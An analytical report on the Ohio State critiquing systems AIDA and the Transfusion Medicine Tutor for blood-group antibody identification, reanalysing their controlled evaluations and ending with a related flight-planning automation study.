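The group wanted AIDA to monitor technologists unobtrusively. AIDA took its input from the technologist's ordinary notes, so it did not need to question them about their reasoning, and someone who made no detectable errors would see few messages or none. Tutoring systems can interrupt more often. After a student requests the Rh typing, TMT asks what the Rh control means, even if the student has done nothing wrong. A working technologist would probably soon find such questions tiresome.

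The group also wanted AIDA to critique both intermediate and final conclusions. Early criticism stops a bad rule-out from shaping the rest of the analysis. Miller and colleagues also argue that help has much more impact while students are still looking at the data than in a summary at the end of the case, though they present this as a design principle, not a result. Final answers need their own checks because every rule-out on a sheet may be acceptable while the answer leaves a reaction unexplained. The final checks also catch people who do the analysis in their heads. If they name an antibody but leave the sheet blank, the protocol check will find that almost every other antibody has not been ruled out.

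Early criticism may interrupt someone who was about to notice the slip themselves. Irandoust describes this as a general trade-off, in which critics that follow the user through the task interfere more than critics that wait for a nearly finished result.

In their 1995 paper, Guerlain and colleagues argue that a critic lets the computer look for errors in the technologist's reasoning, while technologists can judge the computer's reasoning because they have just done the same work. The anti-s message is meant to work this way. The student has just decided that the cell rules out anti-s, so an objection about the dose concerns something they have in mind and can check on the sheet.

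Critiquing relies on users having enough expertise to disagree. Irandoust describes a critic as reminding experts of skills they already have but neglected to use, and a tutor as correcting errors in new knowledge. AIDA did much the same checking for technologists as TMT did for students, so a message that reminded a technologist of something might have been new to a student.

### Which checks depend on the rules that fail

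The checks draw on different knowledge, so a gap in the program's rules does not disable all of them.

The commission and omission checks depend entirely on the rule-out protocol. When the protocol is wrong for a patient, as with a very weak anti-Fy(a), the commission check does not flag the incorrect rule-out, and the omission check flags the technologist for not making it.

The data check depends less on the program's rules, because it needs only the reactions and the manufacturer's list of antigens to find a reacting cell that the answer can't explain. In the ficin example, a critic that checked only rule-outs would have accepted the technologist's wrong answer, anti-C alone. The data check would have flagged the three cells without C that reacted on the untreated panel, even though the program lacked the rule about ficin.

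The same check would also produce a false alarm. If the technologist gave the correct answer, anti-C with anti-Fy(a), the program would flag ficin-treated cells that have a double dose of Fy(a) but did not react. It is confusing for the program to reject both answers, but the cells flagged this time are all on the ficin panel, which should remind anyone who knows about enzymes that ficin destroys the Fy(a) antigen.

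In the protocol check, the typing and the three-and-three rule need only a record of the tests and a count of cells. They still work when other rules are wrong, but they test the antibodies the technologist has named and are poor at revealing a missing one. The requirement to deal with the remaining antibodies does cover missing ones, but it accepts whatever the rule-out protocol accepts.

The probability check uses facts about patients, not about how antibodies react. Suppose an Rh-negative patient has anti-C and an anti-D so weak that it reacts with none of the cells that carry D but not C. The technologist uses one of those cells to rule out anti-D and names anti-C alone. The rule-out satisfies the protocol, and anti-C explains every reaction, so the answer may well pass the other checks. The probability check still triggers a recommendation to recheck, because anti-C without anti-D is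 so unusual in an Rh-negative patient.

Some cases get past all five. A patient might have anti-E and a weak anti-Jk(a), an antibody to a Kidd antigen, that reacts with nothing on the panel. Anti-E alone would then be plausible, explain all the data and possibly meet every requirement of the protocol. The technologist would need another reason to suspect anti-Jk(a), such as a record of it in the patient's history.

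Irandoust's distinction between two types of critic partly explains this pattern. A comparative critic generates its own solution and looks for differences from the user's, so it needs a complete specification of the problem. An analytical critic tests the user's solution against criteria and can work with incomplete knowledge. AIDA combined the two types. Its commission and omission checks compared the technologist's intermediate conclusions with those its own rules would produce, and its final checks were mostly analytical. Experiments are needed to determine how AIDA affects real technologists, including on a case that its knowledge did not fully cover.

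### What became of AIDA

AIDA does not appear to have entered routine use. The group's published work on it consists of experiments with prepared cases and the teaching version. Irandoust's 2006 list of well-known critiquing systems includes AIDA, but this reflects its standing among researchers, not its use in hospitals.

Expectations had been higher in *Computers to aid blood typing*, a magazine article that quotes Philip Smith of the Ohio State group. It describes an imagined emergency room "five years from now", where the type of desktop computer at the blood bank might make the difference between a quick recovery and a long illness or death. Smith was more careful, and stressed the need to find the best way for the computer to share its expertise.

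Dietz and Miller (1993), in *Identifying blood group antibodies…can a computer help?*, describe antibody identification as one of the last areas of laboratory medicine to adopt computers, partly because early programs were slow and cumbersome. They add that technologists sometimes avoided such programs because they found the work intellectually stimulating and did not want to hand it over. That objection applies less to a critic than to partial automation, because a critic leaves the interesting part to the technologist. Dietz and Miller also thought that programs were probably most useful to people who seldom investigate antibodies. These people make the most slips for a critic to catch, but they are also the least likely to notice when the critic is wrong.

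Getting data into the computer was probably a bigger obstacle. In the experiments and the classroom, the program already held the results. In a working laboratory, someone would have to enter each patient's reactions and the antigens on each new batch of panel cells, unless an instrument could supply them. Miller and colleagues report that an instructor took an hour and a half to three hours to create and enter a new case, while students solved one in five to twenty minutes. A working laboratory would spend much less time on entry because it would not need results for every test on the menu, but any typing is extra work for technologists who already have a paper sheet in front of them.

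Other laboratory expert systems also fell short of expectations. According to several specialists cited in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, they ended up mostly in niches. The exceptions run in the background of some laboratory information systems, and many customers may not know they use them every day.

### What current software does

Bio-Rad's *Performance Evaluation of the New Integrated Antibody Identification Software IH-AbID* (2023) suggests that the manufacturer divided the work differently. The software interprets the panel and names the antibodies. The evaluation, a poster involving The Miriam Hospital and Bloodworks Northwest, compares the software's answers with technologists' manual interpretations. The first rows of its table show agreement on several single antibodies, including anti-E, anti-Fy(a) and anti-Jk(a), and on anti-D with anti-C. In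 one sample, neither the software nor the technologist identified an antibody.

Such a comparison measures how often the software and a technologist agree when each interprets the results, but not what technologists do when the software's answer is already on the screen. A laboratory might well use the software that way, which is closer to what the pilot tested. The poster also comes from the company that sells the software and dates from September 2023, so it is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

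Versiti, an American blood-centre organisation, offers doctors, laboratory scientists and nurses a continuing-education talk on the practical use of artificial intelligence in antibody identification. The course description leaves out whether the technologist or the software should interpret the panel first.

Whatever software it buys, a laboratory can have technologists record their own answer before they see the software's. The comparison then serves as a simple critic of final answers. It would alert technologists to a disagreement but, unlike AIDA, would not point to the cell or missing step behind it, and it would give no warning when the software and the technologist made the same mistake.

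## The controlled evaluation of the critiquing system

The pilot had no unaided group, so it could not show whether technologists do better with a critic than with no computer. Guerlain and colleagues presented an evaluation that included such a group at a conference in Vancouver in October 1995. One group of medical technologists solved antibody identification cases with AIDA's critiques, and another solved them with no decision support. Across the four test cases, the AIDA group's final answers were wrong much less often (p < 0.000005).

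All four cases involved more than one antibody, the kind of case that students and laboratory staff had struggled with most in the group's earlier studies. A technologist who stops at the first antibody that explains the reactions gets such a case wrong. AIDA's rules fully covered three of the cases, but the researchers write that its knowledge "was not fully competent" for the fourth.

The researchers called these four cases posttest cases, so the technologists had presumably solved at least one case beforehand. Such a pretest lets researchers check that two small groups start out about equally skilled. Without one, the skill of a few especially good technologists in the AIDA group could be mistaken for an effect of the program.

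### One experiment, reported several times

The Ohio State group described a controlled evaluation of AIDA in two conference papers in 1995 and again in the journal *Human Factors* in 1999. The three papers very probably report the same study, so they don't show that the result has been replicated.

The accounts share details that would be hard to match by accident: all compare technologists using AIDA with technologists who did not receive its critiques, on four cases, three of which the program's knowledge covers. The results are also consistent. In one summary, errors fell by 30 to 60 percent on the covered cases and by 31 percent on the uncovered one. In another, from 1996, they fell by 30 to 62 percent across all four, a range one would expect from combining the two figures. The group cited only one of the 1995 papers as its source for the 1996 summary.

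The overall p-value is below 0.000005 in one account and below 0.000003 in another. The two figures are consistent, since any number below 0.000003 is also below 0.000005. The researchers may have rerun the analysis with a slightly different test or rounded differently, but neither change would affect the result's credibility.

### Why the reductions must be percentage points

According to the group's summaries, errors disappeared on the three covered cases, a reduction of 30 to 60 percent. These two statements contradict each other if the percentages are relative reductions. If ten of 16 technologists get a case wrong without help and none get it wrong with AIDA, errors have fallen by 100 percent, whereas a relative reduction of 60 percent would leave four of the ten errors.

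The statements agree if the reductions are in percentage points. When the AIDA group's error rate is zero, the gap between the groups equals the control group's error rate. So between 30 and 60 percent of the unaided technologists got each covered case wrong.

The 31 percent for the uncovered case comes from the same summary and is almost certainly in the same units. The AIDA group's rate on this case was not zero, so the difference is not enough to calculate either group's rate.

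| | Covered cases (three) | Uncovered case (one) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reduction | 30 to 60 points | 31 points |
| Misidentification rate without AIDA | 30 to 60% | 31 points above the rate with AIDA |
| Misidentification rate with AIDA | 0% | above 0% and at most 69% |

The error rate with AIDA on the uncovered case could have been as high as 69 percent, since the control group's rate was 31 points higher and cannot exceed 100 percent. If the rates were 35 percent without AIDA and 4 percent with it, few technologists who had AIDA got the case wrong. If they were 95 and 64 percent, most got it wrong even with AIDA, and the same 31-point difference would do little to ease concerns about brittleness.

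The percentages also narrow down the possible group sizes, because a group of a given size can produce only certain percentages. If the two groups were equal and nobody dropped out, 13 and 16 are the only sizes up to 20 that can produce both a 31 and a 62 percent difference. With 13 people per group, four make 31 percent and eight make 62 percent. With 16, five make 31 percent and ten make 62.5 percent. Sixteen per group would mean 32 technologists in all, as many as in the pilot, but this isn't evidence that the same people took part in both.

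### What the p-value covers

The table below uses plausible counts to show how much the overall p-value depends on each case, assuming 16 technologists per group. The control group's errors on the easiest and hardest covered cases and the five-person gap on the uncovered case follow from the reported range. The 8 errors on the middle covered case and the counts of 8 and 3 on the uncovered case are guesses. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts.

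| Case | Wrong without AIDA | Wrong with AIDA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, fewest errors | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.04 |
| Covered, middle | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.002 |
| Covered, most errors | 10 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.0002 |
| Uncovered | 8 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0.13 |
| All four | 31 of 64 | 3 of 64 | about 0.00000001 |

The p-value in the last row is much smaller than the published bounds, partly because, like the p-values for the pilot, it treats all the answers as independent. Smaller groups would also give a larger p-value, about 0.0000005 with 13 people per group and similar proportions.

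Pooling adds up the errors from all the cases and makes a single comparison. This is a sensible way to test whether AIDA reduced errors on the whole set, because it uses far more data than any one case provides. But the pooled p-value can be small even when the aid fails badly on one case. Suppose all 16 technologists with AIDA had got the uncovered case wrong, against 8 of 16 without it, which is the kind of failure the Ohio State group worried about. The totals would then be 16 wrong answers with AIDA and 31 without, and the pooled p-value would still be about 0.01.

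The headline figure therefore reflects the covered cases, where the effect was very large. Only the uncovered case is relevant to brittleness.

None of the 16 technologists got any of the three covered cases wrong, but the true error rate on each case for technologists like them could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Pooling the three cases lowers that limit to roughly 6 percent if the answers are independent, which is still a big improvement on 30 to 60 percent.

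### The uncovered case

Guerlain and colleagues report "a trend for improved performance" on the uncovered case, meaning a difference in the expected direction that does not reach the conventional threshold of statistical significance. With 16 people per group and a gap of five, the p-value lies between 0.08 and 0.16 for nearly every possible pair of reconstructed counts. It falls below 0.05 only if the AIDA group made no errors or everyone in the control group erred.

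The experiment was too small to establish whether the critiquing system helped. If the true rates were 50 and 19 percent, researchers would need a little over 30 technologists in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Based on the reconstructed counts, the benefit could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 60 percentage points.

It matters more whether AIDA's faulty knowledge made technologists worse on this case than whether AIDA helped them, and the evidence against harm is stronger than the word "trend" suggests. If AIDA had really raised the error rate from 50 to 70 percent, the chance that 16 technologists with AIDA would make at least five fewer errors than 16 without it would be about two in a thousand. That figure depends on the assumed group size, but large harm on this case is hard to reconcile with a 31-point drop in the error rate.

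#### How a critic with a gap can still help

AIDA could improve answers on a case its rules did not fully cover, probably in part because its other checks still worked. The case involved more than one antibody, and mishandling one part of the analysis was enough for the case to count as not fully covered.

A made-up patient shows how the pieces might interact. The patient has anti-Fy(a) and a weak anti-K. Seven cells give these results.

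| Cell | Fy(a) | K | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | double dose | 0 | 2+ |
| 2 | double dose | 0 | 2+ |
| 3 | double dose | 0 | 2+ |
| 4 | 0 | single dose | 1+ |
| 5 | 0 | single dose | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak anti-K reacts with cell 4 but not with cell 5. Under the protocol in Hamilton and colleagues, the lack of a reaction with cell 5 is enough to rule out anti-K. A critic that applies this protocol and has no rule about weak antibodies therefore wrongly treats anti-K as ruled out.

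As with the weak anti-Fy(a) earlier, the commission check accepts the wrong rule-out and the omission check prompts the user to make it, so up to this point the critic either doesn't help or does harm.

The other checks run when the technologist gives a final answer. If the technologist names anti-Fy(a) alone, the data check flags cell 4, which reacted but has no Fy(a). The technologist then has to explain a weak reaction on a cell whose most obvious feature is K, after ruling out anti-K on a single cell. Someone who knows that weak antibodies can miss some cells should suspect that the rule-out was wrong. If the technologist instead overrules the critic and names anti-Fy(a) with anti-K, the data check flags nothing, since cell 5 carries only a single dose. The protocol check flags that only one reacting cell carries K when the rule requires three. This correctly leads the technologist to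 test more K-positive cells, and more weak reactions would support the answer.

In this example, AIDA gives one piece of bad advice and two pieces of good advice, while a technologist working without it gets none. Whether AIDA helps on balance depends on which messages technologists believe, which depends on what they know about weak antibodies.

#### How errors could remain

Some technologists who used AIDA still misidentified the antibodies in the uncovered case. This could happen in two ways, which have different implications.

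The first is a mistake that the technologist would have made alone and that AIDA fails to flag.

The second is an induced error. In the seven-cell example, a technologist might first suspect anti-K, read that cell 5 rules it out, and drop it. If cell 4 also carries the rare antigen Lu(a), anti-Lu(a) becomes the next candidate. The technologist might then settle on anti-Fy(a) with anti-Lu(a), an answer they would not have reached alone. AIDA would still display a message requesting more cells with Lu(a), so the technologist would have to dismiss it or misread the extra results to end up with that answer. A critic can therefore induce errors even though it does none of the analysis itself.

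The 31-point reduction is a net figure, so it does not show how many people the critiques kept from error and how many they misled. A gap of five people could mean that the critiques helped five and misled none, or that they helped eight and misled three. Distinguishing these cases would require session logs. A designer would want to know which occurred, because the remedy in the second case is to soften or remove the misleading message.

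Commission messages probably induced few errors, because they concern a step the technologist has just taken. Omission messages are riskier because they suggest an action. A designer who wanted to limit the harm from a critic's mistakes might have it flag bad rule-outs firmly and missed rule-outs more tentatively.

### How far the result reaches

The strongest objection is that the experiment used only four cases, and adding technologists would not have answered it. Statistical tests of this kind assess whether the result would hold for other technologists on the same four cases, not whether it would hold for other cases. The program's knowledge covered three of the cases and fell short in only one, but it could fall short in many ways. The program can lack a rule, as with ficin, or apply a rule that is wrong for one kind of patient. The gap may affect one antibody or the whole pattern of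 reactions. A critiquing system might do well on one kind of gap and badly on another, and a single case cannot show how much the results would vary.

The researchers also had to choose the uncovered case. There is no reason to suspect that they set out to pick an easy one, but they knew about the gap in the program, whereas most uncovered cases at the bench would presumably be ones its designers had never thought of. Known gaps may differ from unknown ones. For example, the designers may have recognised this gap because an expert can see from the data that something is wrong, which would also make it easier for a technologist to notice.

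The cases were also all hard. Between 30 and 60 percent of the unaided technologists failed each covered case, so the critic had many errors to catch. Strohm and colleagues found no wrong answers in a year of routine work, so a critic in such a laboratory would mainly catch lapses of protocol and help with the occasional difficult patient.

Hard cases may also make a critic look better than it would in routine work. When most people are making mistakes, most of the critic's messages are justified, and a sensible person learns to take them seriously. In routine work, the technologists in that laboratory made only about 39 lapses per thousand workups. If a critic caught all of them but also raised an unjustified objection in one workup out of ten, only 39 of every 139 messages, or 28 percent, would be right. Technologists might well start to dismiss messages without reading them, including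 the few that mattered. An experiment with four cases is too short for that habit to form.

The setting may also have affected the control group. Participants worked alone on prepared cases and could not ask a colleague, call a reference laboratory or come back to a difficult sample after a break, as technologists at work can. Their unaided error rates of 30 to 60 percent are therefore probably higher than a hospital would see on the same patients. That would exaggerate the benefit of the critic, although many technologists on night shifts also work alone.

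### The missing partial-automation group

Guerlain and colleagues contrast their result on the case the system did not cover with "the usual problems", in which people fail to recover from the faulty reasoning of a brittle, partially automated system. The evidence for those problems comes from other studies, since this experiment had no group with partial automation.

One could try to combine this result with the pilot's, since both studies tested the critic. In the pilot, Guerlain and colleagues found 29 percent more errors when the computer did subtasks than when it critiqued. If that means 29 percentage points, users of the subtask version did about as well as people with no computer, because technologists with the critic beat unaided technologists by 31 points on the uncovered case. If it means a relative increase, they did considerably better than people with no computer. Raising the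 reconstructed error rate of 19 percent with AIDA by 29 percent gives 24 percent, against 50 percent without help.

This arithmetic is rough, because the cases and possibly the critic differed between the two studies, and the pilot's figure may hide serious harm on uncovered cases. Still, it shows that the two experiments together provide little evidence that partial automation leaves people worse off than no computer. They support the weaker claim that people did better when a computer checked their work than when it did part of it. That is enough for a laboratory choosing between the two designs. A laboratory wondering whether to switch off a program that already does the rule-outs would need a comparison between partial automation and no computer, which neither experiment made.

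A version of the 1995 experiment with three groups (unaided, critic and subtask automation) would have supplied the comparison, and the uncovered case would have been the most important test. The prediction would be that the subtask group does best or equal best on the covered cases and finishes them faster, but does worse than the unaided group on the uncovered case. If it did worse there than the critic group but not the unaided group, partial automation would be a weaker aid than critiquing but no worse than having no aid.

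### What exactly the technologists received

Comparing AIDA with no decision support attributes every difference between the two groups to the critiques. How much of the difference the critiques caused depends on what else came with them.

The workspace kept the technologist's marks from one test to the next, which may explain some of the improvement. If the control group used the same screens with the critiques switched off, both groups had the same workspace, so it can't explain a difference between them. If the control group worked on paper, some of the improvement may come from better notes. That could matter for patients with several antibodies, where technologists have to keep track of many open possibilities.

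A written checklist of the protocol's steps would be another. It would remind technologists to type the patient's cells and to find three reacting and three nonreacting cells, two of the steps that AIDA's protocol check covers. On the six-cell panel, a conscientious technologist with a checklist could avoid settling on anti-Fy(a) alone without help from a computer. A checklist would not replace the commission check, because it cannot flag a particular mark on the grounds that the cell has only a single dose. If the AIDA group had a checklist and the control group did not, the experiment would show that the package works, but not whether the checklist alone would have produced much of the benefit.

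This matters especially for the uncovered case. A checklist need not contain a faulty rule about weak antibodies, and advice to gather independent evidence for an answer still applies to patients whom the program's rules do not fit. If such advice produced the 31 points, then AIDA's knowledge could have been much worse without affecting the result, and the finding would be weaker evidence of how well people cope with a faulty critic.

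Training raises a similar problem. Technologists have to learn how to use a critic, and practice cases with critiques also teach them antibody identification. They keep learning during the test, since a person who reads on the first case that they forgot to type the patient's cells will probably remember on the second. On the uncovered case, they may do better because of what they have learned rather than because of anything AIDA displays on that case. This effect would be largest if the uncovered case came last.

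A hospital benefits whether the critic prevents an error by flagging it or by having taught the technologist to avoid it a week earlier, but the difference matters a great deal for the theory. If technologists improve only while the messages are there, the hospital needs the program at every workup, and the program's gaps stay relevant for as long as it is in use. If they keep the improvement, the program could be a course taken once, and its gaps would matter mainly for what they had been taught wrongly. To find out which happens, researchers have to train people with the critic and then test them with its checks switched off.

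## The student experiment with the computer's checks switched off at the test

The Ohio State group ran such a test with students, using TMT. Thirty medical technology students solved a pretest case, worked through a computer course and then solved two more cases with the program's checks switched off. During the course, half had immediate critiques, a paper checklist and an instructor to ask, while the other half only saw a summary after each exercise. The results appeared in 1996, one issue after the pilot.

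### Why critiques alone disappointed

TMT and AIDA seem to have developed side by side, although the group has described TMT as an offshoot of AIDA. Smith, Miller and colleagues presented the tutor at a conference in *The transfusion medicine tutor* (1992), three years before the group reported its evaluation of AIDA with technologists. In a grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the group proposes a tool kit for practitioners as an enhancement of a tutor that already worked.

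The first version of TMT consisted only of complete cases and gave no help until a student made a mistake. In early trials, many students seemed overwhelmed by the amount of material, although they had already covered it in their course.

A complete case requires every skill at once. A message about a single-dose cell corrects one mark, but it doesn't help a student who has no plan for the rest of the case. A technologist who reads the same message usually knows what the rule-out was for and can continue. The researchers concluded that a program that only reacts to errors may be a poor way to teach people with so many difficulties.

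The group's earlier observations of human tutors suggested the same conclusion. The tutor Galdes and Smith analysed often waited before interrupting, but she also did what they call preventive maintenance. If she doubted that a student knew the next step, she asked about it while they were still discussing the current one. She also considered whether an error was a slip or a sign of a misconception before deciding how to handle it. A program that waits for a wrong mark can't prepare a student for the next step, and it would struggle to tell a slip from a misconception based on one mark.

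The researchers therefore added five lessons. The first four taught the subtasks separately, and the fifth used complete cases and taught students how to gather converging evidence. The researchers also wrote a paper checklist of the goals in the program's model of expert performance, with the main knowledge needed to reach each one, so that students could read them before the program flagged an error.

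### Two groups, one course

The experiment took place at a university whose staff had not helped to develop TMT. The students were paid volunteers in their third year of college. They had finished their lectures and laboratory work in blood banking but had not started clinical placements. The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each group.

All the students first learned the screens on a practice case, then took the pretest without any critiques. The pretest case and the first posttest case were a matched pair, and the researchers randomized which one each student saw first, so an easier second case cannot explain an improvement. In both cases, the reactions looked like those of a single antibody but came from two others, as in the six-cell panel. In the second posttest case, one antibody masked another.

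| | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Five lessons with the same practice cases | Yes | Yes |
| Summary after each exercise | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate critiques during the lessons | Yes | No |
| Instructor to ask during the lessons | Yes | No |
| Paper checklist | Lessons and tests | No |
| Computer's checks and summaries during the tests | Off | Off |

The control group was also taught. Each summary pointed out where the student's answer differed from the correct one and described how an expert would have solved the problem. But these students had to work back from a wrong answer to the mistake that caused it, perhaps several test results earlier, whereas students in the treatment group read about a mistake as soon as they made it. In the treatment group's first lesson, the researchers had students make an error on purpose so that they would see a message and the explanation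 in it.

### Large gains in one group only

| Group | Pretest | Matched posttest | Masking posttest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 15 of 15 wrong | 2 of 15 wrong | 1 of 15 wrong |
| Control | 14 of 15 wrong | 11 of 15 wrong | 11 of 15 wrong |

The pretest results show that coursework had done little to prepare the students for a deceptive case. Afterwards, the groups differed by 60 percentage points on the matched case (p = 0.0013) and 67 points on the masking case (p = 0.0002). With only 15 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the matched case runs from about 25 to 78 points, though even 25 points would be a substantial improvement for a short course.

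Three more control students got the matched case right than the pretest. The published test statistic implies that three improved and none got worse, which could easily be due to chance. The lessons, practice cases and experts' solutions therefore did not account for much of the treatment group's gain.

The group's papers differ by one student on the treatment group's results. Obradovich's 1996 Human Factors conference paper, *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor*, gives 80 to 93 percent correct on the posttests, while the counts in the journal article work out to 87 and 93 percent.

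### Which errors fell

The researchers also used the computer's logs to count how many students made each type of error at least once. The table gives the counts for the pretest and the matched posttest, with the published p-values for the posttest comparison.

| Error | Pretest: treatment, control | Posttest: treatment, control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ruling out an antibody the patient has | 7, 5 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |
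| Failing to rule out an antibody when the data allow it | 13, 13 | 5, 11 | 0.03 |
| Not typing the patient's cells | 9, 8 | 1, 8 | 0.007 |
| Not meeting the three-and-three rule | 7, 6 | 1, 6 | 0.04 |
| Leaving a negative reaction unexplained | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| Leaving a positive reaction unexplained | 14, 11 | 2, 8 | 0.03 |

Four of the six errors were significantly less common in the treatment group. The researchers took this as a sign that tutoring worked both for errors the computer could detect during a case and for those it could detect only in the final answer.

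The evidence for individual errors is weaker than it appears in the table. Recalculation shows that the p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test doubles them, which leaves the failure to type the patient's cells as the only one of the six errors compared with a p-value below 0.05. The differences in final answers are large enough that their p-values stay well below 0.05 in a two-sided test.

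Typing is also the most important step in this kind of case, because it can show that the apparent single antibody is implausible. Eight control students skipped this step both before and after the course. In the treatment group, the number fell from nine to one.

Wrongful rule-outs are the most dangerous error in the table and the one that an immediate critique addresses most directly. The number of students who made them fell from seven to two in the treatment group and from five to four in the control group, but the difference between the groups on the posttest was not significant.

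The experiment was too small to show whether the critiques taught students to make safe rule-outs. Only four control students made the error on the posttest, so even if nobody in the treatment group had made it, the difference would barely have been significant (one-sided p = 0.0498). The researchers would have had more to compare if they had also counted bad rule-outs of antibodies that the patient did not have.

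Five of the 15 treatment students still failed to rule out an antibody that the results allowed them to exclude. Only two students in the group gave a wrong final answer, so at least three reached the right answer without finishing the rule-outs.

### After the critic fell silent

Almost all the treatment students did well with the critic switched off, including on the masking case, which had no counterpart in the pretest. This suggests they had learned more than how to respond to its messages. Students who had marked antibodies carelessly, waited for an objection and corrected the mark without learning why it was wrong would probably have done badly.

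The students could still use the checklist during both posttests, so the results show what they could do without the computer's checks, but not without any aid. The checklist set out the procedure step by step, which may be why fewer students skipped the typing or collected too few cells. A student who types the patient's cells because it is the next step on the list may not know what the result is for.

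The students also took the tests straight after the last lesson, so the results don't measure how much they would remember on a clinical placement months later. The researchers don't describe any of the test cases as one that TMT's knowledge failed to cover, so the experiment has no equivalent of the uncovered case in the AIDA evaluation and can't show what students learn from a critic that is sometimes wrong. Students seeing a rule for the first time would probably be more likely than technologists to learn the critic's mistakes.

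The larger difficulty is that the treatment group received critiques, a checklist and an instructor together, and the researchers say they cannot determine how much each contributed. They had set out to provide the best conditions they could for learning with TMT, a reasonable aim after the disappointing early trials.

The instructor's contribution is hard to separate from the program's, even in principle, because the group designed TMT partly as a tool for teachers. The coloured marks let an instructor see where in the analysis a student was going wrong, and the program could show a summary of each student's work. Some of the program's benefit may therefore come from helping instructors teach better.

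The group had wanted to separate these effects. The NIH summary of its grant, which ran from December 1993 to November 1996, describes planned studies of which TMT features influence learning and how much the intelligent tutoring functions add. An experiment on the second question would have given both groups the checklist and the instructor and switched the critiques on for only one.

Later summaries make the program's contribution look clearer than it was. In their 1998 account of TMT's design, Smith and colleagues attribute improvements of 87 to 93 percent to an instructor's use of TMT, compared with 20 percent for the passive version, but do not mention the checklist. These figures are changes in percentage points, and the treatment group started at zero.

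### The second study, without an instructor

*Successful Use of an Expert System to Teach Diagnostic Reasoning* (Smith and colleagues, 1998) reports that teachers asked for a version of TMT that students could use on their own. The group tested this in a second study, and Obradovich reports its results alongside those of the first. Thirty-six students used TMT with all its tutoring functions on and no instructor. Nineteen percent were correct on the pretest and 83 to 86 percent on the posttests (p < 0.001).

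With 36 students, those percentages correspond to seven correct answers before the course and 30 or 31 after it. Smith and colleagues report an improvement of 64 to 66 percent, compared with 87 to 93 percent in the first study. Most of that gap comes from the starting point rather than the removal of the instructor, because nobody in the first treatment group solved the pretest, which left more room to improve. After the course, the error rate was 14 to 17 percent without an instructor and 7 to 13 percent with one, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size.

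The second study therefore suggests that an instructor was not essential. It doesn't show that the instructor made no difference, because the researchers compared students from two separate studies, and those in the second may have been better prepared.

Obradovich mentions no control group for the second study, so the improvement could have come from the lessons and practice alone. That is unlikely, because the first study's control group took the lessons and had improved by only 20 points by the matched posttest. If the 36 students also had the checklist, either the checklist or the critiques could have produced most of the gain. The researchers also coded computer logs and videos of each student to understand what the computer and the teacher contributed. Such records can show how often students needed help and what they did with it, but not how they would have done without the critiques.

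### Students who liked both versions

All 30 students in the first study said that they would recommend the program and that it would be useful as a study tool. In each group, 12 agreed strongly that they would recommend it and three agreed.

The control students were, if anything, slightly more convinced that they had learned something. Nine strongly agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with six in the treatment group. Yet 11 of the 15 control students got each posttest case wrong. They had no obvious way of knowing this, because the researchers switched off the summaries during the tests.

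Obradovich and colleagues (1996) concluded in *The transfusion medicine tutor* that evaluators should rely on objective performance data instead of questionnaires. The advice also applies to critiquing programs in hospitals, because laboratory staff could easily say they liked a new program whether or not it prevented errors.

The instructor also liked TMT and wanted to use it in class, but was neutral on whether it had helped in learning how students solve problems, which was one of the group's design goals. The instructor thought the exception rules for marking rare antibodies were too difficult for students at this level.

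Smith and colleagues report that after the two studies, the group mailed TMT to seven sites for a trial. Instructors received a free copy, and in exchange they and their students filled in questionnaires. The answers could show whether the kit was usable in other classrooms but, by the group's own earlier finding, not whether students there were learning to identify antibodies.

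## Similar comparisons in flight planning and medical diagnosis

Ohio State researchers, including Smith from the blood-bank experiments, also studied how to divide work between people and computers in airline flight planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. In one case the computer's route was poor. One in ten pilots chose it when they had to draw their own routes, three in ten when they could ask the computer for a route, and four in ten when the computer proposed one without being asked.

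More recent trials have tested similar differences with doctors who use AI to diagnose patients.

### Three versions of a route planner

Crews often change course in flight because of storms, traffic or mechanical trouble. The tool showed a map with the planned route, current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen listed each segment of the route and compared up to four alternatives on fuel, time and distance.

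In the first version, pilots sketched a route by clicking on a series of navigational fixes, the named points that airliners fly between. The computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version also let pilots set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route that met them. The third version had both functions and, as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original route, proposed one that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

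The version that searched on request is the closest equivalent of the subtask version in the blood-bank pilot study, and the third version made a full recommendation. None of the three was a critiquing system. The sketching version calculated a route's cost but did not flag problems with it, so pilots using that version did more of the work themselves with nothing to check it.

The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and asked all 30 to think aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the same choice as the computer, though the sketching group never saw the computer's route.

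| | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: went north, like the computer's route (good) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: went north, like the computer's route (debatable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. Most of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. They had to zoom in and choose the next leg at a particular fix, where one option passed close to the forecast storm, and this led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other groups looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. Either route was acceptable, so nobody made an error, but the other groups had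 not considered that the forecast might be wrong.

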